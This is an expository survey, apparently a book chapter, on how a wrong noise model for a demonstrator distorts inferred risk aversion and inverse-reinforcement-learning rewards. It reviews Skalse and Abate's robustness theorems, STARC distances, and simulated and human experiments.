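Economists usually estimate risk aversion from choices between gambles, and these estimates also depend on the noise model. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, examine the standard method, which applies the softmax to expected utilities instead of certainty equivalents. In their opening example, a person chooses between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. A more risk-averse person should choose the gamble less often. But under the standard method with constant absolute risk aversion, the predicted probability of gambling falls only until the risk-aversion coefficient reaches 0.11, then rises.

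They prove that such a turning point exists for every pair of gambles where people below some level of risk aversion prefer one gamble and people above it prefer the other. A high coefficient of risk aversion brings the utilities of all the payoffs close together, so the noise outweighs the differences between them. The same choice frequencies can therefore fit two different coefficients, and the method cannot detect risk aversion above a certain level.

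The gridworld has the same problem. Applying the softmax to expected utilities gives ρ = 0.79 for the 71%, instead of 1.11. Adding 10 to the payoffs of both the gamble and the safe move changes no preference under constant absolute risk aversion, but the predicted probability of playing safe then never exceeds 50.1%, so no ρ fits the data. Apesteguia and Ballester show that using certainty equivalents avoids the problem when one option is a sure payoff, as it is here, but not when two gambles share the same worst payoff.

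Their remedy puts the noise in the risk coefficient, so that a person is more cautious on some occasions than on others. They compared the two methods on 7,928 choices by 253 Danish adults. The standard method estimated relative risk aversion, which concerns gambles that scale with wealth, at 0.66, and theirs estimated it at 0.75. Among the most risk-averse fifth, the estimates were 1.47 and 1.87. They attribute the gap to bias in the standard method, and it is wider among more cautious people, which fits their theory. But nobody knows these people's true risk aversion, so the comparison shows more clearly that the noise model affects the estimate than which estimate is right.

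These were one-off choices with no later decisions to anticipate, so the remedy doesn't address the error in the gridworld. If the coefficient has logistic noise of scale 1, the soft-optimal demonstrator's 71% implies an average ρ of 1.15, although the true ρ is zero. The analyst still has to account for the four actions that follow the safe move.

In *Stochastically more risk averse*, Wilcox (2008) calls one noisy chooser more risk-averse than another if the first chooses the safer gamble more often whenever two gambles have the same average payoff but one is more spread out. A higher estimated coefficient of risk aversion doesn't guarantee this, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary while the size of the noise is fixed. His remedy, contextual utility, measures utility differences relative to the gap between the best and worst payoffs on offer. Apesteguia and Ballester find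 that this works for the three-payoff gambles he considers but can fail with more payoffs.

In the gridworld, raising the safe payoff to 0.5 gives both options the same average payoff. The non-anticipating demonstrator plays safe half the time, regardless of where the later options are. The soft-optimal demonstrator plays safe 80% of the time when the four good actions follow the safe move and 20% of the time when they follow the gamble. Neither demonstrator is more risk-averse than the other by Wilcox's standard, which requires the comparison to hold for every pair, but an analyst who saw only one layout could easily conclude that one is.

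Experiments with people have produced a similar change of sign. Several studies had reported that people with lower cognitive ability are more risk-averse. Andersson, Holm and colleagues, in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, suspected that these people might just choose more randomly. Random choices pull the share of safe answers towards a half, which looks like risk aversion in a task where most people should gamble and like risk-seeking in a task where most should not. By varying the task, Andersson and colleagues produced both negative and positive correlations between risk aversion and cognitive ability in a sample of the Danish population. The correlation was no longer significant once they allowed some people to choose more randomly than others.

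Soft-optimal planning could produce the same pattern in a task with later choices, because it adds a bonus of 1.39/β for having four good actions available. In the gridworld, if the learner knows β and assumes the non-anticipating model, a demonstrator with β = 2 appears to have ρ = 0.38, and a noisier one with β = 1 appears to have ρ = 1.11. If the four good actions come after the gamble instead, the noisier demonstrator appears more risk-seeking.

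## What the robustness theorems prove

The gridworld examples show that a wrong noise model can reverse an analyst's conclusions, but a few chosen cases can't show how general the problem is. Skalse and Abate's theorems cover every reward function and every environment with finitely many states and actions. They proved the first in 2023, mainly for analysts who want to know what a person prefers. Analysts who only want to imitate the demonstrator have less to worry about, since a wrong model can still reproduce its behaviour.

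### When a wrong model is good enough

In this framework, a behavioural model maps a reward to a policy. The demonstrator follows model g, while the analyst assumes model f. With unlimited data, the analyst sees the policy g(R), where R is the demonstrator's true reward, and finds a reward R̂ such that f(R̂) = g(R). The model f is robust to g if, for every true reward R, every R̂ that fits is equivalent to R.

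The definition has three further conditions. The analyst's model must be able to produce every policy the demonstrator might show, since otherwise the analyst could see data that no reward explains. When that model is correct, it must return a reward equivalent to the true one. The two models must also differ. The non-anticipating and soft-optimal models meet the first condition, because each can produce any policy that gives every action some probability.

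Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R̂ and R to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

The robustness theorems prove that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant turns one into the other. A policy's expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by the policy's discounted visits to each state–action pair. If two rewards rank all policies alike, their expected returns must satisfy J₁ = aJ₂ + b with a > 0. Scaling accounts for a, and shaping for b.

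Most of the later results depend on one lemma. It assumes that inference with a model f recovers a reward equivalent to the true one whenever f is correct. Under that assumption, f is robust to a different model g exactly when, for every reward R, the behaviour g predicts for R is what f predicts for some reward equivalent to R. For the two standard models, the error formula implies that a soft-optimal demonstrator with reward R behaves exactly like a non-anticipating one with reward R + h. The non-anticipating model is therefore robust to soft-optimal demonstrators only if R + h is equivalent to R for every R.

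### Keeping the optimal policies

Theorem 3.1 of the 2023 paper gives the exact conditions under which the non-anticipating model meets the weaker standard. The model preserves the optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator gives every action nonzero probability and, in every state, its most likely actions are exactly the ones with the highest Q*.

Under the non-anticipating model, the most likely actions are always the optimal ones, so the analyst concludes that whatever the demonstrator does most often is optimal, regardless of the other probabilities. This conclusion is correct exactly when the demonstrator passes the test.

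Many noisy agents pass, including the Q-learning agent on the cliff if it splits its choices evenly between equally good moves, because it follows Q* except when it moves at random. The Sarsa agent fails because it takes a detour that would be pointless for an agent that never slipped. The self-consistent traveller also fails because it takes the direct train more than half the time, even though the junction route has the higher Q*.

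Soft-optimal demonstrators can also fail, because they can choose a worse option more often than a better one. For example, one demonstrator heads for the junction 55% of the time when the corridor is better. Skalse and Abate explicitly exclude soft-optimal demonstrators from the class that passes.

The test is needlessly strict about ties. If two actions are equally good and the demonstrator takes one of them 51% of the time, the analyst concludes that only that action is optimal. The test counts this as a failure because the learned reward has fewer optimal policies than the true reward, but an agent that optimises the learned reward still behaves optimally under the true one.

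Skalse and Abate conclude that the non-anticipating model is "substantially more robust to misspecification" than the model that assumes an optimal demonstrator. This doesn't make the non-anticipating model a safe choice when one doesn't know how the demonstrator plans, because the optimal-demonstrator model isn't robust to any misspecification. The set of optimal actions in each state contains exactly the information needed to recover the optimal policies, so any error in interpreting it does harm. A softmax policy also contains the sizes of the differences between actions. The weaker standard ignores these sizes, so the non-anticipating model can be wrong about them without harm. An error about which action is most likely still does harm, and a demonstrator's anticipation of its own noise can change which action that is.

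Skalse and Abate also place the soft-optimal model's robustness somewhere between that of the other two models, but their theorems give less support for this. For the full ranking, the results for the two noisy models have the same form. For optimal policies, Skalse and Abate state no theorem about the soft-optimal model. By the lemma, that model preserves the optimal policies if the demonstrator always acts like a soft-optimal agent whose reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. They write that this condition seems hard to express as an intuitive property of the demonstrator.

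An example shows that non-anticipating demonstrators can fail the criterion. When the junction is better by 0.5, such a demonstrator goes there 62% of the time, but under the soft-optimal fit the corridor appears better by 0.19.

The same conclusion follows from a lemma in the paper's appendix, which shows that robustness is symmetric between models that can produce the same policies. Since the non-anticipating model isn't robust to soft-optimal demonstrators, the soft-optimal model can't be robust to non-anticipating ones. The symmetry holds because every counterexample consists of one policy with two explanations. A demonstrator who heads for the junction 55% of the time may be soft-optimal, with the corridor better by 0.5, or non-anticipating, with the junction better by 0.19. In either case, an analyst who adopts the wrong explanation picks the wrong route.

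This symmetry concerns only whether counterexamples exist. As before, the two mistakes can still lead to different behaviour.

### Keeping the whole ranking

The stronger standard allows far fewer modelling errors. By Theorem 3.2, the non-anticipating model preserves the ranking of all policies only if the demonstrator is also non-anticipating, though its β may differ. Theorem 3.4 is the same result for the soft-optimal model, where only the entropy weight can be wrong.

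Both proofs use the fact that, under either model, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Those two changes don't affect the ranking, nor does changing the reward's scale. The scale is therefore the only thing the analyst can safely get wrong, and a wrong scale is equivalent to a wrong β.

So neither model is robust when the demonstrator follows the other, except in environments where the two predict the same behaviour, such as those where actions don't affect the next state. In the error formula, R + h ranks all policies as R does only if h is a multiple of R plus terms that the ranking ignores. In the examples, h depends on how many good actions are available in a state, and there is no reason for h to be a multiple of the reward.

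In these theorems, β may vary with the reward function but not from one state to another. A non-anticipating walker who concentrates harder on a ledge than in a field violates this condition. The walker's most likely action is still the best one in every state, so the non-anticipating model recovers the optimal policies, but it doesn't generally recover the ranking of policies.

The ranking matters when the agent that uses the learned reward will itself be imperfect. In the example of the ledge and the field, the penalty is 1,000 for falling and 1 for entering the field. The demonstrator moves at random 10% of the time but doesn't plan for it. It passes the test of Theorem 3.1, so the non-anticipating fit recovers the right optimal policy, walking the ledge. But because the demonstrator takes each wrong action 5% of the time, the analyst infers the same penalty, 2.94, for falling and for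 entering the field.

Suppose a robot with this learned reward has a 1% chance of slipping off the ledge in each of the three cells, whatever action it takes. Under the learned reward, the ledge has an expected penalty of 0.09 and the field a penalty of 2.94, so the robot takes the ledge. Under the true reward, the ledge has an expected penalty of about 30 and the field a penalty of 1. The learned reward is equivalent to the true one by the weaker standard, but it still leads this robot to choose the far worse route.

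### How far the learned reward is from the true one

Both standards are all-or-nothing because an equivalence relation can't distinguish a small error in the reward from a large one, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge in the longer of their 2024 papers on misspecification. Their shorter 2024 paper, on sensitivity, replaces equivalence with a distance.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan used the Euclidean distance between rewards, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be far apart by this measure even though they rank all policies the same way, as R and 100R do. Two rewards can also be close together even though they rank policies in opposite orders, as 0.001R and −0.001R do.

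They use a distance called STARC instead. To compute it, take all the rewards that differ from R only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and pick the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters. Do the same for R̂, then halve the Euclidean distance between the two results. The answer is 0 if R and R̂ rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. (For two rewards at right angles to each other, Skalse and Abate give a distance of about 0.5, but by their definition it is half of √2, or 0.71.)

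A model is ε-robust to a demonstrator if the learned reward R̂ is always within a distance ε of the true reward R, with the same side conditions as before. If an agent switches to a policy whose return under R̂ is at least as high as that of its old one, its loss under R is at most the STARC distance between R and R̂, times the difference between the best and worst possible returns, times a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. The worst such loss also has a matching lower bound, so it can be low only if the distance is small.

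This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it measures loss against the range between the best and worst possible returns, which makes it of little use for an agent that would never choose the worst policy. In the earlier two-room example, an agent that optimises the non-anticipating fit to a soft-optimal demonstrator loses all of the 5.4 it could have earned, yet the STARC distance between R and R + h is only 0.016. The worst policy takes the strict room's −20 action forever and returns −180, so the range is 185.4 and the loss is only 3% of it.

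Theorem 1 of the sensitivity paper extends the earlier lemma to distances between rewards. If the distance between R and R̂ is zero whenever the model is right, then f is ε-robust to g exactly when, for every true reward, g produces the behaviour that f would produce for some reward within ε of it. Corollary 1 applies this to the two standard models. There, the second reward may differ from the true one by any amount of shaping, S′-redistribution and rescaling, plus one shift whose size is at most roughly ε times the length of the true reward with its shaping terms removed.

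### Small rewards

For confusion between the two standard models, the shift is h, so the question is whether h also shrinks when the rewards do. If all the rewards become small while β stays fixed, the soft-optimal demonstrator acts almost at random, and h is approximately

h(s) ≈ log|A|/β − (max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a))

where the mean is the plain average over the actions. The first term is large but the same in every state, so it has no effect on the ranking in a task that never ends. The second term varies between states, and β doesn't appear in it. It shrinks only as fast as the rewards themselves, so relative to the rewards the error never becomes small.

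A demonstrator that expects to act almost at random values a state by the average value of its actions, plus an entropy bonus that is nearly the same in every state. The analyst assumes that the demonstrator values a state by the value of its best action, and so has to account for the difference in the inferred reward.

A version of the two-room example shows how this depends on the scale of the rewards. The two actions in the strict room give rewards of k and −2k, and both actions in the free room give 0, again with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. An agent that never errs gets k more per step in the strict room. The table shows the result when the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the analyst fits the non-anticipating model, and an agent then optimises the learned reward.

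| k | Demonstrator chooses the strict room | Inferred advantage of the strict room per step | STARC distance | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49% | −0.005 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 41% | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 96% | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 9.3 | 0.015 | 0 |

As k falls, the distance settles at 0.26 and the agent loses all the reward it could have earned. Raising β doesn't remove the problem, because for any β, small enough rewards bring the distance back to 0.26. So the non-anticipating model isn't ε-robust to soft-optimal demonstrators here for any ε below about a quarter.

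This is consistent with the earlier bound, because the two results measure different things. By that bound, optimising the learned reward loses at most log|A|/(β(1 − γ)), which is 6.93 in every row of the table, and every loss there is well below it. STARC ignores scale, so a loss of 0.09 counts as much as a loss of 900 if each is the same share of its possible range, and the theorems require a guarantee for all rewards at once. The bound is in the units of the true reward and shrinks as β grows. If the bound for a parcel-delivery robot comes to a few pence a day, the owner can ignore it, even though under some conceivable reward function those few pence would be all there is to earn.

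Still, the analyst needs some independent idea of the reward's units to use the bound, because behaviour doesn't determine the reward's scale. The analyst can tell from the data whether the rewards are large compared with 1/β, and the table suggests that this is what matters. The fit went wrong in the two rows where the demonstrator was close to indifferent between the rooms.

### Small changes in behaviour

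Skalse and Abate prove that a nearly correct noise model does not guarantee that an analyst will avoid these reward errors.

Suppose the demonstrator's policy is always within a distance δ of what the analyst's model predicts. Theorem 2 states that the learned reward is then guaranteed to be within ε of the true one if and only if any two rewards more than ε apart lead to policies more than δ apart. To see why this condition is necessary, suppose two rewards more than ε apart lead to policies within δ of each other. A demonstrator could swap these two policies and behave as the model predicts for every other reward. Its behaviour would stay within δ of the prediction, but the analyst would mistake each of the two rewards for the other.

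By Theorem 3, no continuous model meets this condition for any δ above zero and any ε below 1. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy, and both standard models are continuous. The proof uses a tiny reward and its negative. They rank all policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1, but each produces almost the same policy as a reward of zero.

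In the first row of the table, a mild example, a non-anticipating agent with k = 0.01 would choose the strict room 52% of the time, and the soft-optimal one chooses it 49% of the time. This three-percentage-point difference is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

Excluding tiny rewards as unimportant doesn't solve the problem, as Skalse and Abate point out. Adding the same large shaping term to the tiny reward and its negative makes both long in the Euclidean sense, so a minimum length doesn't exclude them. The shaping term doesn't affect the policies or their ranking.

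The reply works better if the analyst measures length after removing the shaping terms, as STARC does. If this length must lie between two fixed positive numbers, then under the standard models, rewards that are ε apart always lead to policies that differ by at least some minimum amount. This is because the models are continuous and never give the same policy to two rewards that rank policies differently. The upper limit is needed because very large rewards make the demonstrator almost deterministic, so its behaviour shows only its favourite actions. With both limits, an accurate enough noise model does guarantee a good reward, although the required accuracy may be very high.

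This doesn't help an analyst who confuses the two standard models, since their predictions may differ greatly. In the ledge example, one demonstrator chose the field 75% of the time and the other 27%.

### Worst cases and likely rewards

These theorems describe worst cases, so one odd pair of rewards is enough to make a model count as not robust, even if the analyst would never encounter that pair. Skalse and Abate accept this, but answer that their definitions also work for a restricted class of rewards, such as sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. Suppose the true reward belongs to some class with a probability of 95%, and the learning algorithm returns a member of that class whenever one fits the data. If the assumed model is robust on the class, the learned reward is good enough with a probability of at least 95%.

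The answer is correct, but the difficulty is then choosing the class of rewards. The 2023 paper proves that restricting the class changes little by itself. On a smaller class, a model is robust to the demonstrators that act, for rewards in that class, like some demonstrator it is robust to without the restriction. Some common restrictions, such as letting rewards depend only on the state, don't exclude R + h.

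Other restrictions exclude R + h without leading the analyst back to R. A sparse reward plus h is usually not sparse, because h is positive wherever the demonstrator hesitates. A weighted sum of a few road features usually can't reproduce h either. The class may then contain no reward that explains the demonstrator's policy under the wrong model. If it doesn't, the theorems don't apply, because they require that the analyst's model can produce every policy the demonstrator might show. What the analyst learns then depends on how the algorithm handles a poor fit.

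Requiring a minimum gap between the best action and the others does help. The soft-optimal demonstrator's Q-values exceed Q* by between zero and γ log|A|/(β(1 − γ)). If the best action in every state beats every other action under Q* by more than this upper limit, it is also the demonstrator's most likely action, and by Theorem 3.1 the non-anticipating fit keeps it optimal. The same gap makes the soft-optimal fit safe for a non-anticipating demonstrator, because subtracting h lowers the value of what follows an action by no more than the limit. In the table's example, the gap between the two rooms is 9k and the limit is 6.24, so the choice of room is safe for any k above 0.69, although the reversal actually stops at about 0.48.

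Few demonstrators choose the best action consistently enough to meet this condition. With two actions and γ = 0.9, a non-anticipating demonstrator with the required gap takes the best action more than 512 times as often as the other, whatever β is. With four actions and γ = 0.99, the ratio must exceed 4⁹⁹, or about 10⁵⁹. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and many fits will be fine without it, but an analyst can't rely on the condition in a long task.

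The theorems assume unlimited data, and having less makes matters worse in practice. An analyst with a limited number of demonstrations can only estimate the policy. Skalse and Abate point out that this estimate is a slightly altered version of the true policy, which is the situation in Theorem 3. In the first row of the table, the demonstrator chooses the free room 51.1% of the time. After 2,000 visits to the hall, the standard error of that percentage is still 1.1 points, so even an analyst with the right noise model could easily infer the wrong preference.

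## Evidence from simulated and human demonstrators

The robustness theorems cover worst cases, so they leave open how large the reward error is in ordinary tasks. The direct way to find out is to simulate a demonstrator with a known reward under one standard model, fit the other model to its behaviour, and measure how much true reward is lost by using the fitted reward. No study published by late 2026 appears to have done this. The taxi-route comparison and the later work on Google Maps trips fitted both models to the same data, but nobody knew the drivers' true rewards, so those studies could compare only predictions. The closest experiments with known rewards vary factors such as how far ahead the demonstrator looks or what it believes about its surroundings, rather than its anticipation of its own noise.

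### Three agents called "Boltzmann"

Three of these experiments use the label "Boltzmann", each for a different agent. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) applies the softmax to Q*, which gives the non-anticipating model. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) averages the Q-values over the agent's own noisy choices, as the self-consistent model does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses the log-sum-exp, so its agent is soft-optimal. Anca Dragan co-authored all three papers, so the meaning changed even among close collaborators.

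Unusually, Cundy and Filan (2018) present two of the definitions together in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe the softmax over Q* as the common model of human planning, add that a Boltzmann policy can also be self-consistent, and use the self-consistent version. They acknowledge that a task may have several self-consistent policies but report no trouble from this in practice.

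As a reminder of how much the models differ, the last column gives each agent's value for the railway junction.

| Study | How its "Boltzmann" agent values a state | Model | Value of the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Maximum | Non-anticipating | 1.000 |
| Chan and colleagues | Softmax-weighted average | Self-consistent | 0.731 |
| Cundy and Filan | Softmax-weighted average | Self-consistent | 0.731 |
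| Hong and colleagues | Log-sum-exp | Soft-optimal | 1.313 |

*LESS is More* (2020) uses the label in another way, for a single softmax over the total rewards of whole trajectories. When outcomes are certain, this model is the same as the soft-optimal model and has the same difficulty with near-duplicates. The paper proposes a correction for similarity, and the corrected model predicted human decisions better.

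A finding about "Boltzmann" demonstrators in one of these papers therefore may not hold in another. Chan and colleagues call their version the most popular stochastic model in reward inference and cite Ziebart's 2010 method for it, but that method uses the log-sum-exp.

### Crossing demonstrators with assumed planners

Shah and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could learn a demonstrator's biases from data instead of assuming them. They simulated demonstrators on random 14-by-14 gridworlds with seven rewarding or penalising squares and inferred a reward for each grid. They then planned optimally with the inferred reward and recorded the true reward earned by the plan as a percentage of the best possible.

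The simulated demonstrators include an optimal agent and several biased ones. The overconfident agent overestimates the probability of a move's most likely outcome, and the underconfident agent underestimates it. Two others discount the future hyperbolically. The naive one doesn't anticipate that its preferences will change, while the sophisticated one does. Each agent also has a noisy version, which chooses actions by applying a softmax to its Q-values but doesn't account for this noise when planning.

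The next table gives the percentages for three assumed planners. The first two are neural networks that Shah and colleagues trained, one to imitate an optimal agent and the other a non-anticipating agent. The third computes soft-optimal values exactly, using the log-sum-exp.

| Demonstrator | Network imitating an optimal agent | Network imitating a non-anticipating agent | Exact log-sum-exp planner |
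|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 98.1 |
| Noisy, otherwise unbiased | 8.5 | 90.7 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 92.1 |
| Noisy and naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 47.7 |
| Noisy and sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 48.0 |

The 8.7% in the second row comes from the experiment in the literature that is closest to the missing one. A non-anticipating demonstrator produced the data, the analyst's planner used soft-optimal values, and the inferred reward was almost worthless. h might explain this, since an exact soft-optimal fit to such data gives a multiple of R − h at any temperature.

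But the experiment can't establish that h was responsible. Shah and colleagues used the log-sum-exp only as a differentiable substitute for the maximum and didn't state its temperature. The network that imitated an optimal agent, which has no entropy bonus, scored almost the same. The log-sum-exp planner also did well on the underconfident demonstrator, whose choices had the same kind of noise. A clean test would need an exact non-anticipating planner as a control, but this experiment had only a neural approximation of one.

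The table gives better evidence on whether to allow for noise at all. Assuming noise when the demonstrator had none reduced the score from 87.3% to 73.9%, while assuming no noise when the demonstrator was noisy reduced it from 90.7% to 8.5%. This fits Skalse and Abate's theorem that the optimal-demonstrator model is not robust to any misspecification.

Foresight made little difference here. The naive and sophisticated demonstrators differ in whether they anticipate their own later choices, yet their scores are within three points of each other under each assumed planner. However, the sophisticated demonstrator anticipates a predictable change of preference rather than noise, and many random grids may contain no temptation that would make the two behave differently.

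Learning the planner from data worked better on average than assuming either fixed model. The network that was first trained on tasks with known rewards averaged 89.5%, compared with 79.7% for the network that assumed demonstrators don't anticipate their own noise. But approximating the planner reduced performance. For optimal demonstrators, the exact planner reached 98.1% and the learned one 86.9%. An analyst with a good idea of how the demonstrator plans may therefore do better with an exact planner based on a slightly wrong model than with a flexible learned one.

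### Wrong models of biased demonstrators

Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrational demonstrator, including short-sighted, optimistic and loss-averse ones and their self-consistent Boltzmann agent. They used 20 random environments with ten states and two actions. The analyst watched up to 30 steps at a time, knowing that the true reward function was one of 64 possibilities, and computed the exact probability of each.

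The analyst's score was its log loss, minus the log of the probability it assigned to the true reward. An analyst who spreads belief evenly over 64 rewards scores 4.16. One who is confident in a wrong reward and gives the true reward a probability of 0.001 does worse, scoring 6.91.

When the analyst assumed the self-consistent model with β = 10 but the demonstrator had some other bias, inference could do worse than the prior. In one gridworld, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a small nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further off, and the analyst concludes that the large reward can't be worth much more than the small one.

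Getting the kind of bias right was often enough, even with the wrong strength. An analyst who knew that the demonstrator was short-sighted but assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness also did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. By analogy, an analyst who knows whether a demonstrator anticipates its noise could tolerate an imprecise β, which agrees with the earlier result that a wrong β only rescales the reward. These findings don't establish that a mistake about anticipation is as damaging as a mistake about short-sightedness, because Chan and colleagues compared a noisy model with systematic planning errors, not two noisy agents that value the future differently. With two actions and β = 10, the self-consistent and non-anticipating models differ by the expected regret, which is at most 0.028 per step.

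Their other main result is that a biased demonstrator can reveal more about its reward than a rational one, provided the analyst has the right model, because its behaviour may vary more with the reward. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, a driver that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and the log loss was 1.383, close to the 1.386 from pure guessing. A driver that planned three steps ahead behaved differently under different rewards, and the log loss fell to 0.690. Noise and bias are therefore useful evidence if the analyst models them correctly, but mismodelling them can lead to confident mistakes.

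### Small errors in the model

Hong and colleagues ask whether a nearly correct model of the demonstrator guarantees a nearly correct inferred reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the log ratio of the true to the predicted probability of the demonstrator's choices, averaged over those choices. It is zero when the true and predicted probabilities agree. They measure the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

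Their first, negative result is that for continuous actions, any assumed model and any finite data set, one can construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model in every state but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers are more rewarding. The analyst sees the person choose 1 once and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but the person greatly overvalues numbers in a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that this bias barely changes the overall distribution of choices.

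Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to occur in exactly the actions that appear in the data. That is a fair point about their own construction, but it doesn't apply to Skalse and Abate's similar theorem, which holds even with unlimited data and doesn't depend on an unlucky sample.

The positive result requires strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter increases, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. A small grid breaks the condition if going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If the condition holds with curvature of at least c, then

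E[squared parameter error] ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The bound on the squared distance is proportional to the divergence, so halving the divergence reduces the bound on the distance by only 29%. As stated, the condition also fails wherever a choice doesn't depend on the parameter, because the log-probability is then flat. The proof requires curvature only on average over the data, so this problem looks fixable.

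Suppose the unknown parameter in the corridor and junction example is the junction's advantage, which lies between −1 and 1 and has a true value of −0.5. The soft-optimal demonstrator chooses the junction 55% of the time, while the non-anticipating model with the true reward predicts 38%. The divergence for this choice is 0.06 and c is 0.13, so the bound on the squared error is about 0.9. The actual squared error is 0.48, which is within the bound, but the inferred advantage is +0.19, so the analyst picks the wrong route. Under the theorem, better models eventually give better rewards, but confusing the two standard models may be too large an error for this to help.

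Hong and colleagues then tested how the two errors are related. In three small gridworlds, the demonstrator either underestimated how often its moves would go astray or discounted the future too heavily, and the analyst had to infer how much the goal was worth. Small divergences went with small reward errors. But the demonstrator and the analyst's model both used the log-sum-exp throughout, so the analyst was never wrong about whether the demonstrator anticipated its own noise.

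Hong and colleagues also tested ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The parameter to be inferred was the pad's position, so the experimenters knew what the players were trying to do, which is rare with human demonstrators. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to copy the players, then mixed more and more of it into a near-optimal model. As the mixture came closer to human behaviour, the inferred position became more accurate. The result supports work on better models of people, although in practice an analyst wouldn't have a copy of the human policy to mix in.

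### Experiments since 2025

More recent studies focus on attention and foresight. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates people who overlook parts of their surroundings and fits standard inverse reinforcement learning to their behaviour. Although the fit could adjust extra rewards, the inverse temperature, a rate of random choice and the discount rate, the best-fitting policy was much noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Fitting a model with the wrong kind of error can therefore make a systematic limitation look like randomness. This would lead to an overestimate of h, which is larger for noisier demonstrators.

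*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Its method learns one reward, trains several policies that sum this reward over different numbers of steps, and mixes the policies according to the situation. The standard method used for comparison assumes soft-optimal planning over the whole future. On held-out episodes, the new method's most likely predicted action matched the real one 64.7% of the time in the crossing task and 71.8% in the highway task, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for the standard method.

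Some of that gain may come from the mixing weights, which Kim and colleagues fit directly to the participants' actions. The learned reward was also consistent with the one from the standard method, so prediction improved greatly with little change in the inferred preferences. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) reports a related problem in simulated sequential choices, where the model that best predicted unseen data wasn't always the one that had generated the choices.

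People cannot plan for their own noise beyond the point where their planning stops. Under the ten-step compromise that Barnes and colleagues fitted to road trips, a demonstrator facing the 100-cell ledge would count the options in only about nine later cells, and would give up about 6 units of reward to avoid the ledge instead of 69. If people's foresight is short, the two standard models differ much less on long routes than the full-horizon formulas imply, though they can still differ on the next few choices.

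*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows theoretically that a slightly wrong inverse temperature is a mild error within the soft-optimal family. The demonstrator's resulting loss is at most a constant times the square of the relative mismatch, so cutting the mismatch from 50% to 10% makes the bound 25 times smaller. The analysis requires one nearby reward to explain the demonstrator in every environment. A non-anticipating demonstrator generally fails this requirement because R − h depends on where the demonstrator is undecided, which changes with the environment's layout.

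### Unsteady hands

None of these experiments measures whether people plan for their own noise, but research on movement has measured this for motor noise. In 2003, Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy asked people to touch a small target on a screen very quickly. Hitting the target earned points, and hitting a nearby penalty zone lost them. At that speed, the finger's landing points scatter around the point the person aims at. People aimed away from the penalty zone, and further away when the penalty or their own scatter was larger. They earned close to the most points their scatter allowed.

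A simplified version shows what such planning involves. Suppose the target is a strip 18 mm wide worth 100 points, with a wide penalty strip along one side, and the finger's scatter is a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. The best aim lies beyond the middle of the target by

σ² × log(1 + penalty/100) / 18 mm

With a penalty of 500, a person with σ = 4 mm should shift by 1.6 mm, and a steadier person with σ = 2 mm by 0.4 mm. Raising the penalty to 5,000 increases the first person's shift to 3.5 mm. The shift keeps growing with the penalty, whereas a softmax demonstrator on a ledge hardly responds to a deeper drop.

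In the experiment, the person chooses an aim, and motor scatter determines where the finger lands. In a Markov decision process, the aim is the action and the scatter belongs in the transition probabilities. All three models already average over the possible next states, so even a non-anticipating demonstrator plans for an unsteady hand. The experiment therefore does not show that people follow the self-consistent model. It is a reason to measure motor scatter and include it in the transition probabilities, but it leaves open how to model errors in the choice of aim.

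People don't always allow enough for their own variability. O'Brien and Ahmed (2013) had people move a cursor as close as they could to the edge of a virtual cliff by reaching with an arm or leaning with the whole body. Participants earned more the closer they stopped, but lost points if they went over. They stopped closer to the edge than was best given the variability of their movements, and by a larger margin when leaning. They may have underestimated how much they sway, or they may have enjoyed the gamble.

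An analyst who assumes that people know their own scatter can badly misestimate their rewards. Suppose a person loses one point for each centimetre they stop short of the edge and 100 points for going over, and their scatter σ is 1 cm. The best aim is 2.7 cm from the edge. A person who believes that σ is 0.5 cm aims for 1.5 cm and goes over 7% of the time. With the true scatter, this aim is optimal only if the penalty for going over is about 7.5 points, so the analyst underestimates how much the person dislikes going over by a factor of 13. Changing the softmax model wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the person's beliefs about the transitions.

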